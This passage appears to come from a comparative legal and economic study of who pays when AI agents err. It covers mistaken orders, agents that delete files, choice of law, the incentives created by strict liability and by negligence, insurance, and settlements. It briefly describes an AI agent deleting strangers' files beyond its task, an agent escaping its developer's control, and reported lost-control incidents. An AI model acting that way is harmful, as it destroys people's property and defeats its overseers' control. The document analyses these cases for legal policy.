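If one of the seller's employees spots the order before the system accepts it, realises it must be wrong and lets it through, the retailer has a good case under every set of rules. The seller's knowledge is more than the "reason to know" American law requires. It also meets the second condition of Article 8 of the Model Law, so the retailer wins under that article if it could not reasonably have expected its agent's action. A country that enacts the Model Law without Article 8 falls back on its own law of mistake, and actual knowledge is enough even in England. Under the *Quoine* rule, anything the people running a program learn before the contract counts.

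Singapore's courts had already decided a case of this kind with human buyers. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), an online shop offered laser printers for 66 Singapore dollars instead of 3,854. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The court held the contracts void because the buyers knew the price was a mistake.

Suppose instead that the retailer is a new customer and nobody looks at the order. If nothing about the order seems odd, the retailer cannot use Article 8, and it would also lose in England and Singapore. In the United States, it could still argue that the contract would be unconscionable to enforce, and a court can sometimes undo a contract on that ground even if the other side suspected nothing. California's Supreme Court did this in *Donovan v RRL* (2001), after a newspaper mistakenly advertised a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The retailer's case is weaker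 than the car dealer's because the retailer would receive goods worth what it paid.

The rules give different results when the retailer has bought 100 units a month for years and nobody at the seller sees the order for 10,000. In the United States, the past orders probably gave the seller reason to know that this one was a mistake, though the retailer must still show that it did not bear the risk of its own agent's error. Article 8 should also help the retailer, provided the court asks what a reasonable person would have noticed. Without Article 8, the retailer would probably lose in England, where someone at the seller must actually have known of the mistake.

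The retailer would probably lose under *Quoine* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020) as well if the seller's software follows fixed rules. But that decision allows a court to infer actual knowledge from the circumstances, and wilful blindness counts as knowledge. A seller that switched off its alerts for odd orders to avoid learning of mistakes could therefore be treated as having known of them. If the retailer relied on equity instead, the court would also weigh the retailer's own carelessness.

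Any agreement between the parties may matter more than these rules. UNCITRAL drafted Article 8 to preserve arrangements such as a trading platform's rules for reversing erroneous transactions. A retailer that bought through a marketplace should check the marketplace's rules first.

If the retailer loses, it may owe less than the full price of 200,000 euros. Under American, English and Singapore sales law, a buyer that wrongly refuses goods normally owes damages instead of the price. If the retailer keeps the 100 units it needs and the seller resells the other 9,900 at 17 euros each instead of 20, the seller's loss is 29,700 euros plus the cost of the resale.

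### The results compared

The results in the table apply if everyone involved is in the same country and, for the EU, if the new directive covers the agent. "Uncertain" marks results that no court has reached on comparable facts.

| Incident and rules | Possible defendants | What decides the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: American uniform act | Retailer | Whether the seller had reason to know of the error, and who bore the risk | Uncertain; the retailer has a fair chance if it always ordered 100 |
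| A: Model Law with Article 8 | Retailer | Whether the retailer could have expected the order, and whether the seller ought to have known it did not | Uncertain; the retailer has a fair chance if it always ordered 100 |
| A: Model Law without Article 8 | Retailer | National law of mistake | Uncertain; varies by country |
| A: *Quoine* | Retailer | What the seller's programmer or staff knew before the contract | Retailer probably liable if the seller's software follows fixed rules; uncertain if the seller uses an AI agent |
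| B: California | Deployer, provider, developer | Carelessness, or a defect if the agent is a product; whether files are property | 3,000 euros: uncertain. 80,000 euros: uncertain |
| B: EU | Consumer: mainly the provider or developer. Firm: mainly the deployer | Consumer: defect, damage and causation. Firm: usually fault, under national law | 3,000 euros: uncertain, but probably recoverable. 80,000 euros: not under the directive; uncertain under national law |
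| B: England | Deployer, provider, developer | Duty of care, carelessness and causation; whether files are property | 3,000 euros: uncertain, doubtful. 80,000 euros: uncertain, more doubtful |
| B: Japan | Deployer, provider, developer | Negligence, including a duty to strangers, and causation | 3,000 euros: uncertain. 80,000 euros: uncertain |
| B: China | Deployer, provider, developer | Fault and causation; breach of a duty of care if the loss is purely financial | 3,000 euros: uncertain. 80,000 euros: uncertain |
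| B: Vietnam | Deployer, and others who caused the loss | Infringement of a protected right or interest, damage and causation | 3,000 euros: uncertain, fairly favourable. 80,000 euros: uncertain, fairly favourable |

### Why the results for incident B differ

The consumer's prospects differ most between the EU and England, because only the EU's strict liability clearly covers software and private data. An English claimant has to prove negligence instead, which includes showing that the provider owed a duty of care to a stranger. A&O Shearman notes that English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class of people, and a provider would argue that everyone whose files its agent might reach is such a class.

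The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 made English law on digital property slightly more flexible by letting judges recognise kinds of personal property that are neither physical objects nor legal claims. It does not list these kinds, and ordinary files are weaker candidates than cryptoassets because many people can hold identical copies of a file at once.

The countries rank differently for the firm because it cannot use the EU directive. Its chances are better in countries with a broad general rule on compensation, such as France, Japan and Vietnam, than in Germany or England, where it must first show that its loss falls within a protected category.

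California's general rules also look broad, but similarly broad wording did not help the businesses near the leaking gas storage site, whose losses were purely economic. Section 1708 of the Civil Code forbids people to injure others' property or infringe "any of their rights", according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary of existing law. Section 1714(a) makes people responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary.

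In California, both victims might be able to sue for conversion, a tort that makes people liable for disposing of someone else's property, even by honest mistake. In *Kremen v Cohen* (2003), a registrar had transferred the domain name sex.com after receiving a forged letter. A federal appeals court held that the name was property protected by California's law of conversion. If files qualify too, the victims would not have to prove that the deployer was careless. But conversion requires an intentional act, and telling an agent to tidy up does not obviously show an intention to delete these particular files. The claim is not available in England, because the House of Lords confined conversion to tangible things in *OBG v Allan* (2007).

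Vietnam's row would change if the Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems covered storage agents, because the deployer would then be strictly liable to both victims. *Autonomous AI* (Stanford, 2025), a survey chapter from the law firm CMS, compares a similar proposal to nuclear law. The proposal would place liability on one company, either the developer or the deployer, and require that company to carry insurance, which Vietnam only encourages.

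### When the parties are in different countries

Suppose the provider is in California, the deployer in Germany, the consumer in Italy and the small firm in France, and the files were on a server in Ireland. An EU court would decide which country's law applies to each victim's claim under the Rome II Regulation, which covers claims that do not arise from a contract. The United Kingdom kept the regulation after Brexit, so an English court would apply much the same rules.

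Article 5 of Rome II governs the consumer's product liability claim. Unless the victim and defendant live in the same country, the court tries these laws in order:

1. The law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was on sale there.
2. The law of the country where someone acquired the product, if it was on sale there.
3. The law of the country where the damage occurred, if the product was on sale there.

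The consumer can therefore rely on Italian law, including the rules that implement the directive, if the provider sold its agent in Italy. The provider could insist on California law only if it could not reasonably have foreseen that its agent, or one of the same type, would be on sale in Italy. A company that accepts Italian customers online would struggle to prove that. If it succeeded, the consumer would lose the directive's strict liability and have to argue about whether an agent is a product. A court can also apply another country's law if the case is manifestly more closely connected with that country.

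France, the Netherlands, Spain and several other member states apply a 1973 Hague convention instead of Article 5, so the same product liability claim can come under a different law if the victim sues in one of those countries.

The firm's negligence claim against the deployer comes under Article 4, which normally selects the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the deployer acted or where any indirect consequences occur. The deployer could argue that the damage was the deletion on the Irish server and that the lost business in France was an indirect consequence. Irish law would then apply, and like English law it restricts claims for pure economic loss. The firm would reply that the damage occurred in France, where it used its files, and that French law therefore applies, allowing it to recover its 80,000 euros if it proves fault.

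The firm's argument is more sensible, because customers often don't know where their cloud provider stores their files, and the provider may keep copies in several countries. But the question is unsettled, and the answer could decide the whole claim.

According to METI, Japan also usually applies the law of the place where the harmful result occurred to torts. A victim in Japan could therefore normally use Japanese law against a foreign provider. Even if foreign law governs, foreign victims who sue a Japanese provider in Japan can recover only if the facts also amount to a tort under Japanese law, and they can get only the remedies that Japanese law allows. The Italian consumer might therefore have to prove negligence in Tokyo, although the directive does not require it.

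The contract in incident A will often specify which law applies. If it does not, an EU court normally applies the law of the seller's country, unless the UN convention on international sales governs the deal.

### Finding a court and collecting the money

The victims can sue the German deployer in Germany or where the harmful event occurred, which again raises the question of the server's location. Each member state generally applies its own jurisdiction rules to claims against the California provider.

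Japanese courts can hear a tort claim against a foreign company if the harmful result occurred in Japan, unless nobody could normally have foreseen that. They can also hear claims about business that a foreign company does in Japan, even if it has no office there. METI treats offering a service in Japanese as an important sign that a company does business in Japan.

In England, a claimant usually needs the court's permission to serve a claim on a defendant in the United States, and must show that there is a serious issue to be tried. In *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), the Court of Appeal let a claim proceed against software developers abroad because it was arguable that they owed duties to the owner of allegedly stolen cryptocurrency. Uncertain law can therefore help a claimant at this stage, because a novel claim only has to be arguable.

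A judgment from one EU country is generally enforceable in another without a separate court procedure. For cross-border claims of up to 5,000 euros, the consumer could also use the European Small Claims Procedure, which relies mainly on written forms and does not require a lawyer. The procedure would be useful against an Irish subsidiary that had imported the agent, but the firm's claim far exceeds the limit.

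Collecting from a developer with no assets in Europe is much harder. The EU and the United States have no treaty in force on enforcing each other's court judgments. The United States has signed the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention but not ratified it. Even between parties to the convention, such as the EU and the United Kingdom, its main provision on tort judgments covers only injury and damage to tangible property, so a judgment about deleted files would need another basis for enforcement.

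California has its own statute on recognising foreign money judgments, but the provider could still object that the Italian or French court had no jurisdiction over it. Answering that objection could easily cost more than 3,000 euros in lawyers' fees.

Suing in California avoids this problem, but a court there may decide that the case should be heard abroad. In *Stangvik v Shiley* (1991), Norwegian and Swedish families sued a California company over heart valves that had failed. The state's Supreme Court upheld a stay of the cases because Scandinavia was the more suitable place to hear them, even though the company had designed and made the valves in California.

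Businesses with a contract can make enforcement easier by agreeing to arbitration, because most countries, including the United States, Japan and China, enforce foreign arbitral awards under the New York Convention. METI suggests that arbitrators or mediators with AI expertise may also suit these disputes better than a court. The retailer in incident A could have negotiated an arbitration clause with its provider, but the victims in incident B had no contract that could include one. They could arbitrate only if the defendant agreed after the deletion, and a foreign developer that expects a court judgment against it to be unenforceable has little reason to agree.

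## Which rules reward safer agent design

Liability rules affect what companies do before an accident as well as who pays afterwards. Economists consider a precaution worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, where expected harm is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Judge Learned Hand turned this into a test for negligence in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) states the test more generally. If x is spending on care, h is the harm and p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, the best x minimizes x + p(x)h.

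Suppose a company builds a storage agent and runs it on a shared drive. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent will delete other people's files and cause a loss of 200,000 euros, so the expected harm is 4,000 euros a year. A confirmation step before each deletion would cost 1,500 euros a year and cut the chance to 0.5%, which lowers the expected harm by 3,000 euros, to 1,000 euros a year.

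A company that has to pay for the whole loss will add the safety step, which costs 1,500 euros. But if the victims can recover only 20,000 euros, the step lowers the company's expected payments by only 300 euros, from 400 to 100, so the company will leave it out. The step pays for itself only if the company expects to pay at least 100,000 euros, half of the loss, when harm occurs.

Such a gap can arise when the law excludes part of the loss, victims don't sue or the company has no money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents these possibilities with a single fraction, the share of the harm that deployers bear. As that share falls towards zero, deployers spend less on checking their agents. The paper adds that one deployer's checking produces tools and knowledge that others can use, so each has a further reason to leave the work to someone else.

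Liability can fail to encourage care when suing would cost the victim more than the loss. In one of Shavell's examples, a loss of 100 is certain unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which cuts the probability to 1%. Suing would cost the victim 200, so no victim sues and the injurer spends nothing on care. If victims could commit to suing anyway, the expected total cost, including the lawsuits, would fall from 100 to 4. The consumer in incident B is in much the same position, with 3,000 euros at stake and an opaque agent to investigate.

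### Where strict liability and negligence differ

If courts work perfectly and victims recover everything, the company adds the confirmation step under either rule. Under strict liability, spending 1,500 euros on the step saves it 3,000 in payments. Under negligence, the same spending saves the whole 4,000, because a court would count the step as part of reasonable care and the company would owe nothing for the accidents that still happen. Negligence preserves this incentive slightly better when victims recover only part of their losses, because the step pays for itself once the company expects to pay 75,000 euros for a careless accident, compared with 100,000 per accident under strict liability.

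That advantage depends on the court knowing which precautions to require. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under strict liability, the firm might buy a safer one because it will have to pay for any accident. Under negligence, it might keep the old crane, knowing that a victim would struggle to prove a clear need for a new one. Much of the work of making an agent safe raises the same problem. Few victims could prove that a reasonable provider would have run another thousand unusual test cases or delayed a release by a week.

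Software leaves more evidence than a building site. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that courts can use logs, risk assessments and design choices, such as weak or robust safeguards, to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. But the defendant usually decides what to log. Under negligence, a company could gain by keeping poor records unless courts hold the gaps against it. *Acting with AI* (2026) likewise argues that missing evidence is "not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

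Strict liability also affects how much companies use their agents. Even with the confirmation step, the storage agent causes 1,000 euros of expected harm a year. If the agent saves the company 2,000 euros in staff time and the step costs 1,500 euros, the company gains 500 euros while strangers lose 1,000. Under negligence, the company keeps using the agent because it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. Under strict liability, it would stop or look for a better agent. The difference matters more for software than for cranes because software is easier to copy. Ten thousand such agents would cause 10 million euros of expected harm a year without anyone being negligent.

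American law largely loses this advantage because it does not treat activities in common use as abnormally dangerous. Shavell calls this restriction a mistake. He found it in no other country and traces it to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement of Torts in 1938. The restriction would rule out strict liability for agents once their use became common. But Shavell would keep the separate requirement that an activity be significantly dangerous, which most office agents would not meet.

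Negligence has a matching advantage when victims can protect themselves, because people who know they will bear any loss a careful company causes have a reason to keep backups. Strict liability removes that reason, but courts can restore it by reducing or refusing compensation to careless victims. However, Shavell shows that no liability rule based only on the parties' care leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, so lawmakers have to decide whose activity matters more. In incident B, the deployer's activity matters more, because persuading people to store fewer photographs would achieve little.

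Neither rule works well against a company that cannot pay, which economists call judgment-proof. If the company in the example has assets of only 20,000 euros, strict liability for the full loss gives it the same 300-euro saving as before. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit among the factors that determine whether liability or direct safety regulation works better. A regulator can require the confirmation step even from a company with no assets.

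It is unclear whether strict liability or negligence leads to lower legal costs. Strict liability produces more claims, but each is usually cheaper because nobody has to argue about whether the defendant was careless. Shavell cites estimates that the American system spends a dollar or more on such costs for every dollar victims receive.

### The two sides of the debate over agents

The case for strict liability is strongest when the victim did not choose to rely on the agent. Herbosch compares a client who chooses an AI tool over a lawyer with a patient who does not know that AI has read a scan. Only the client can weigh the risk, so making the patient bear the loss would not prevent harm. Herbosch would make developers of complex agents strictly liable and deployers liable only if they were careless, with more care expected of deployers whom the developer had informed better. This would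 also give developers a reason to explain their agents' weaknesses.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains why the incentive has to work through companies. A bonus or penalty may improve an employee's behavior, but it has no such effect on software unless someone designs the software to seek money, which would create new conflicts with its user. AI agents also often cause harm through incompetence rather than the disloyalty common among human agents. Fines and damages can correct incompetence only if they fall on someone able to retrain, restrict or withdraw the agent.

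Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that exceeds its assets and insurance, so the prospect of liability deters it too little (the "judgment-proof" problem). Weil proposes strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. If an agent escaped its developer's control and did 50,000 euros of damage, the award would also reflect the disaster that nearly happened. The company would therefore pay for the risk while it still could. However, a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and a large error could be as harmful as no award.

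The best argument for negligence is that it separates careful companies from careless ones. A developer that tests thoroughly can defend itself, and the whole industry can learn which precaution to adopt from a judgment that explains what went wrong. Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Negligence also puts less of a burden on technology whose benefits go to other people. Herbosch accepts that strict liability has a real drawback here, because a developer whose cars prevent accidents has to pay for the crashes they cause but cannot charge everyone they save. Herbosch proposes that insurance schemes or public subsidies carry part of the cost, because reducing compensation would leave it with the victims.

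The rules also differ less than they seem to. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American "strict" product liability has moved towards negligence for design and warning defects, where claimants must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. The EU's test of the safety people are entitled to expect could move the same way if judges base those expectations on what careful providers do. Providers would then again get no reward for the unobserved test cases.

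### Evidence from medical devices

Companies often warn that liability will stop them innovating. The best evidence comes from medical devices and gives some support to both sides.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies a sudden rise in liability risk for suppliers of implant materials. In 1990, Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed a similar course. Large suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market, which brought them little revenue.

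A study of American patents from 1985 to 1995 compared implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with other medical devices. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell among American firms relative to foreign ones, which had better access to other suppliers. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly. In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began to recover four to five years later.

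Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. Like DuPont, a model developer sells one product to many industries. It might forbid customers to use its model in medicine or law if lawsuits there cost more than the business was worth, and small firms that build on the model would then lose their supplier. But DuPont sold a raw material and left implant makers to test their own products, whereas a model developer shapes how an agent behaves and can often correct it after release. Exempting the developer from liability would therefore remove an incentive to prevent harm from a company that can do so.

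A second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), examined lawsuits against the device makers themselves, following 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. While a mass lawsuit was under way, which took about seven years on average, a defendant became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. The drop for other firms in that category was about half as large. The effect did not spread to other categories and disappeared soon after the litigation ended. The firms' patenting did not slow.

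Devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits also appeared safer, with deaths and injuries making up a smaller share of reported problems. Defendants filed more safety-related patents during the litigation. The researchers had no figures on how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per patient. The smaller share of serious reports could partly reflect changes in reporting or in which patients received the devices.

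This is encouraging for supporters of liability, but it applies only partly to software agents. American regulators review many medical devices before sale, and the injuries are physical, so victims have strong claims. Most software agents need no approval, and much of the harm they do is financial. Seven years is also a long time in AI, so a slowdown that was temporary for a maker of hip implants could outlast several generations of agents. But a provider can add a confirmation step to an existing agent in days, without waiting for a regulator's approval.

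### Experiments and models about AI

The closest evidence on juries comes from an experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 199 American participants to judge two of four invented accidents each. In one of the four, an AI deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that supplied the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again.

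Among participants who passed the attention checks, 36% gave the AI some of the blame at first. In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI, at least part of its share later went to the victim or the user instead of the supplier. Some of these participants had scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 judgments where the comparison was possible, the victim or user received more blame than proportional scaling would produce.

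One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the supplier, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI as an option, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the supplier and 45% to the user. The supplier's share fell even though its product could no longer be blamed separately. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $15,000 less than if the supplier had absorbed the AI's share.

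Nguyen and colleagues suggest that courts could limit the harm by letting victims collect everything they are owed from any company that carelessly deployed or used generative AI. That would help when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim. The study's participants worked alone online, without lawyers or other jurors to challenge them. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still available, so some answers may have changed only because participants reconsidered them.

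Other experiments suggest that making users pay for an AI's mistakes may not be enough to make them supervise it properly. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who had money at stake overrode the AI's advice more often and answered more accurately. But AI advice made participants much less willing to withhold judgment, whether or not they had money at stake. This result is more directly relevant to private users with a personal AI assistant than to companies, which have options the participants lacked, such as training staff or requiring a second check.

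Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to its model to several competing businesses. The developer and the businesses can all pay for extra safety training, but accidents cost only the businesses money. In the model, competition leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little because it has to bargain over fees, and so captures only part of the gain from making every customer's product safer.

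In this model, higher fines for accidents increase total safety investment but reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI. Tsoy finds similar results when the developer is liable, presumably because the companies can adjust their fees. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes identical businesses and perfect enforcement. Its main measure of welfare leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers, so it cannot show how much protection strangers need.

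*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a different model and finds that a weak safety standard can make the final product less safe if it applies only to businesses adapting a general-purpose AI model. This happens because the developer does less when it knows those businesses must do more. Tsoy's model does not produce this effect, a difference Tsoy attributes to simpler assumptions about costs and competition. Both models give lawmakers a reason to check what developers will do before placing every duty on deployers.

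### Whom each rule pushes to act

The contract rules that attribute an agent's orders to its user give the retailer in incident A a strong reason to set a maximum order size. Setting one takes almost no effort, and the retailer knows best how much stock it needs. The retailer is therefore probably what economists call the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost.

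The seller could also easily catch the error by comparing each order with earlier ones. But under the *Quoine* rule, an alert that reaches the seller's staff in time may give them the knowledge that makes the contract void. A seller that never installed an alert is safer, as long as it was not deliberately avoiding the truth. Article 8 of the UN Model Law is more sensible because its test is what sellers ought to have known, so a seller cannot keep a windfall by leaving out the check.

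Attribution works less well when the user has no control over the fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the human who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the agent's faulty memory or search layer is not. The approver can read more carefully but cannot fix that layer. Under negligence, the approver may also have no reason to disagree with the machine. *Explainability matters* (2025), a study of liability for medical AI, observes that following the machine's recommendation appears legally safer for a doctor.

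Strict liability for manufacturers, as in the EU, gives the companies that can change an agent's design a reason to make it safer. This incentive is weaker than the name suggests because the rule covers only some losses. In incident B, the provider would owe the consumer 3,000 of the 83,000 euros lost, or less than 4%. If a confirmation step is worth adding only when at least half of the loss is recoverable, as in the example, one such incident would fall far short of justifying it. But a widely used agent could delete the private files of thousands of people at once, which would make the provider liable for much more. A safeguard added for consumers would also usually protect businesses, because an agent cannot easily tell family photographs from invoices.

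Vietnam's rule for high-risk systems gives deployers a reason to choose suppliers carefully and to stop using agents whose harms outweigh their benefits. It gives developers a reason to make agents safer only if deployers can recover their losses from them or switch to other suppliers. In discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions gives both developers and deployers a reason to reduce harm because, as Nguyen and colleagues report, it divides responsibility between them according to their relative fault.

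Giving companies credit for following guidelines, as Japan does, rewards precautions they can document. If official guidance recommends approval before permanent deletion, a deployer that spends 1,500 euros on a confirmation step reduces its risk and gains evidence for its defence. But it gains little from a better safeguard that no guideline mentions. The Hangzhou court's industry-average standard for accuracy has a similar effect.

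*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes much stronger credit. Developers that joined an approved private scheme would be immune from tort claims over harm from users' misuse of their models. In the example's terms, the recoverable loss would be zero, so liability would give a developer no reason to exceed the scheme's requirements. The paper also considers a weaker version that would preserve some of that incentive, in which courts would presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

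In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court gave manufacturers immunity from most state-law claims over medical devices that had passed the federal regulator's strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that mass lawsuits over these devices then declined relative to those over other high-risk devices. However, the regulator had examined each device in detail, whereas companies that adopt voluntary AI guidelines usually assess themselves.

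California's bar on blaming the AI adds less to the incentive for safer design, because few companies would have relied on that defence anyway. The mock-jury results suggest another weakness, because jurors who privately blame the AI may still shift part of that blame to the user or the victim, even when a judge stops the defendant from arguing that the AI acted alone.

### Contracts, insurance and settlements

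Contracts can shift these incentives to a different company. Suppose a provider now supplies the storage agent to a deployer for 20,000 euros a year, the files at risk belong to the deployer, and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, a common limit for business software. The confirmation step again saves the provider only 300 euros a year. But the deployer bears the other 180,000 euros of any loss, so the step would save it 2,700 euros a year. The deployer therefore has a good reason to add the step itself or pay the provider 1,500 euros to add it.

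A cap therefore does little harm if the deployer understands the risk and can reduce it. If the fault is in the model's training, the deployer can only restrict the agent or find another supplier. If the files belong to strangers who have no claim against the deployer, neither company has a financial reason to add the step. Nguyen and colleagues would leave the division of liability between a developer and the company deploying its model mainly to contract, because corporations can negotiate before an accident or settle afterwards. That is less realistic for a small business on standard terms.

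An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's liability, can shift the cost of harm to either the provider or the customer. A provider that has to cover its customers' losses has more reason to improve the agent, but its customers have less reason to restrict what the agent can do. Attaching conditions to the indemnity can restore the customers' incentive. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI tools, provided they used the built-in filters and other safeguards. A provider could similarly cover wrongful deletions if the customer had left the confirmation step on. If the customer has to indemnify the provider instead, the provider has little to lose from a bad design as long as the customer can pay. The EU's ban on excluding liability to injured people does not affect these agreements.

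Shavell shows that insurance preserves a company's incentive to take care if insurers can observe how much care it takes and set the premium accordingly. In the original example, an insurer that covered the full loss and charged only for expected claims would charge 4,000 euros a year without the confirmation step and 1,000 with it. The company would add the step to get the lower premium. If the insurer cannot check and charges everyone 2,500 euros, adding the step does not lower the company's premium. The insurer can respond by covering only part of the loss, so that the company must pay the rest and still has a reason to take care.

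Insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. An exclusion may give a wealthy company more reason to be careful, because the company has to pay for its own accidents. If a company has few assets, however, an exclusion can leave victims with nothing and give the company little reason to be careful.

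Compulsory insurance could help with companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such a "judgment-proof" company won't voluntarily insure against losses it could never pay. If the law requires insurance, the company must pay a regular premium, which it can reduce by becoming safer. But this works only if insurers can price the risk. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, has not caused frequent disasters, so insurers have few claims on which to base a premium. If they charge every developer much the same, the requirement will compensate victims without rewarding safer design.

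Confidential settlements also weaken the incentive. The company compensates the victim who sued, but other victims may never learn that the agent caused their loss or that someone has already been compensated for it. If only one victim in ten discovers the cause and recovers the full 200,000 euros, the company expects to pay an average of 20,000 euros per accident, which is again too little to justify the confirmation step. Other developers also lose the chance to learn from the failure.

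Medical devices show how much publicity matters to whether harm leads to lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept 5.8 million reports of problems with certain devices in an undisclosed database. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely but hidden ones did not; lawyers could not act on problems they did not know about. The finding bears directly on California's allegation that OpenAI disclosed only some of the incidents in which it lost control of agents.

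Some legislatures limit secrecy in settlements. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act makes a settlement term unenforceable if it conceals a public hazard, defined as something that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. An agent that gives dangerous medical advice could plausibly qualify. It is doubtful that deleted files count as an injury, so a provider could probably still settle a case like incident B without its other customers learning of the fault.
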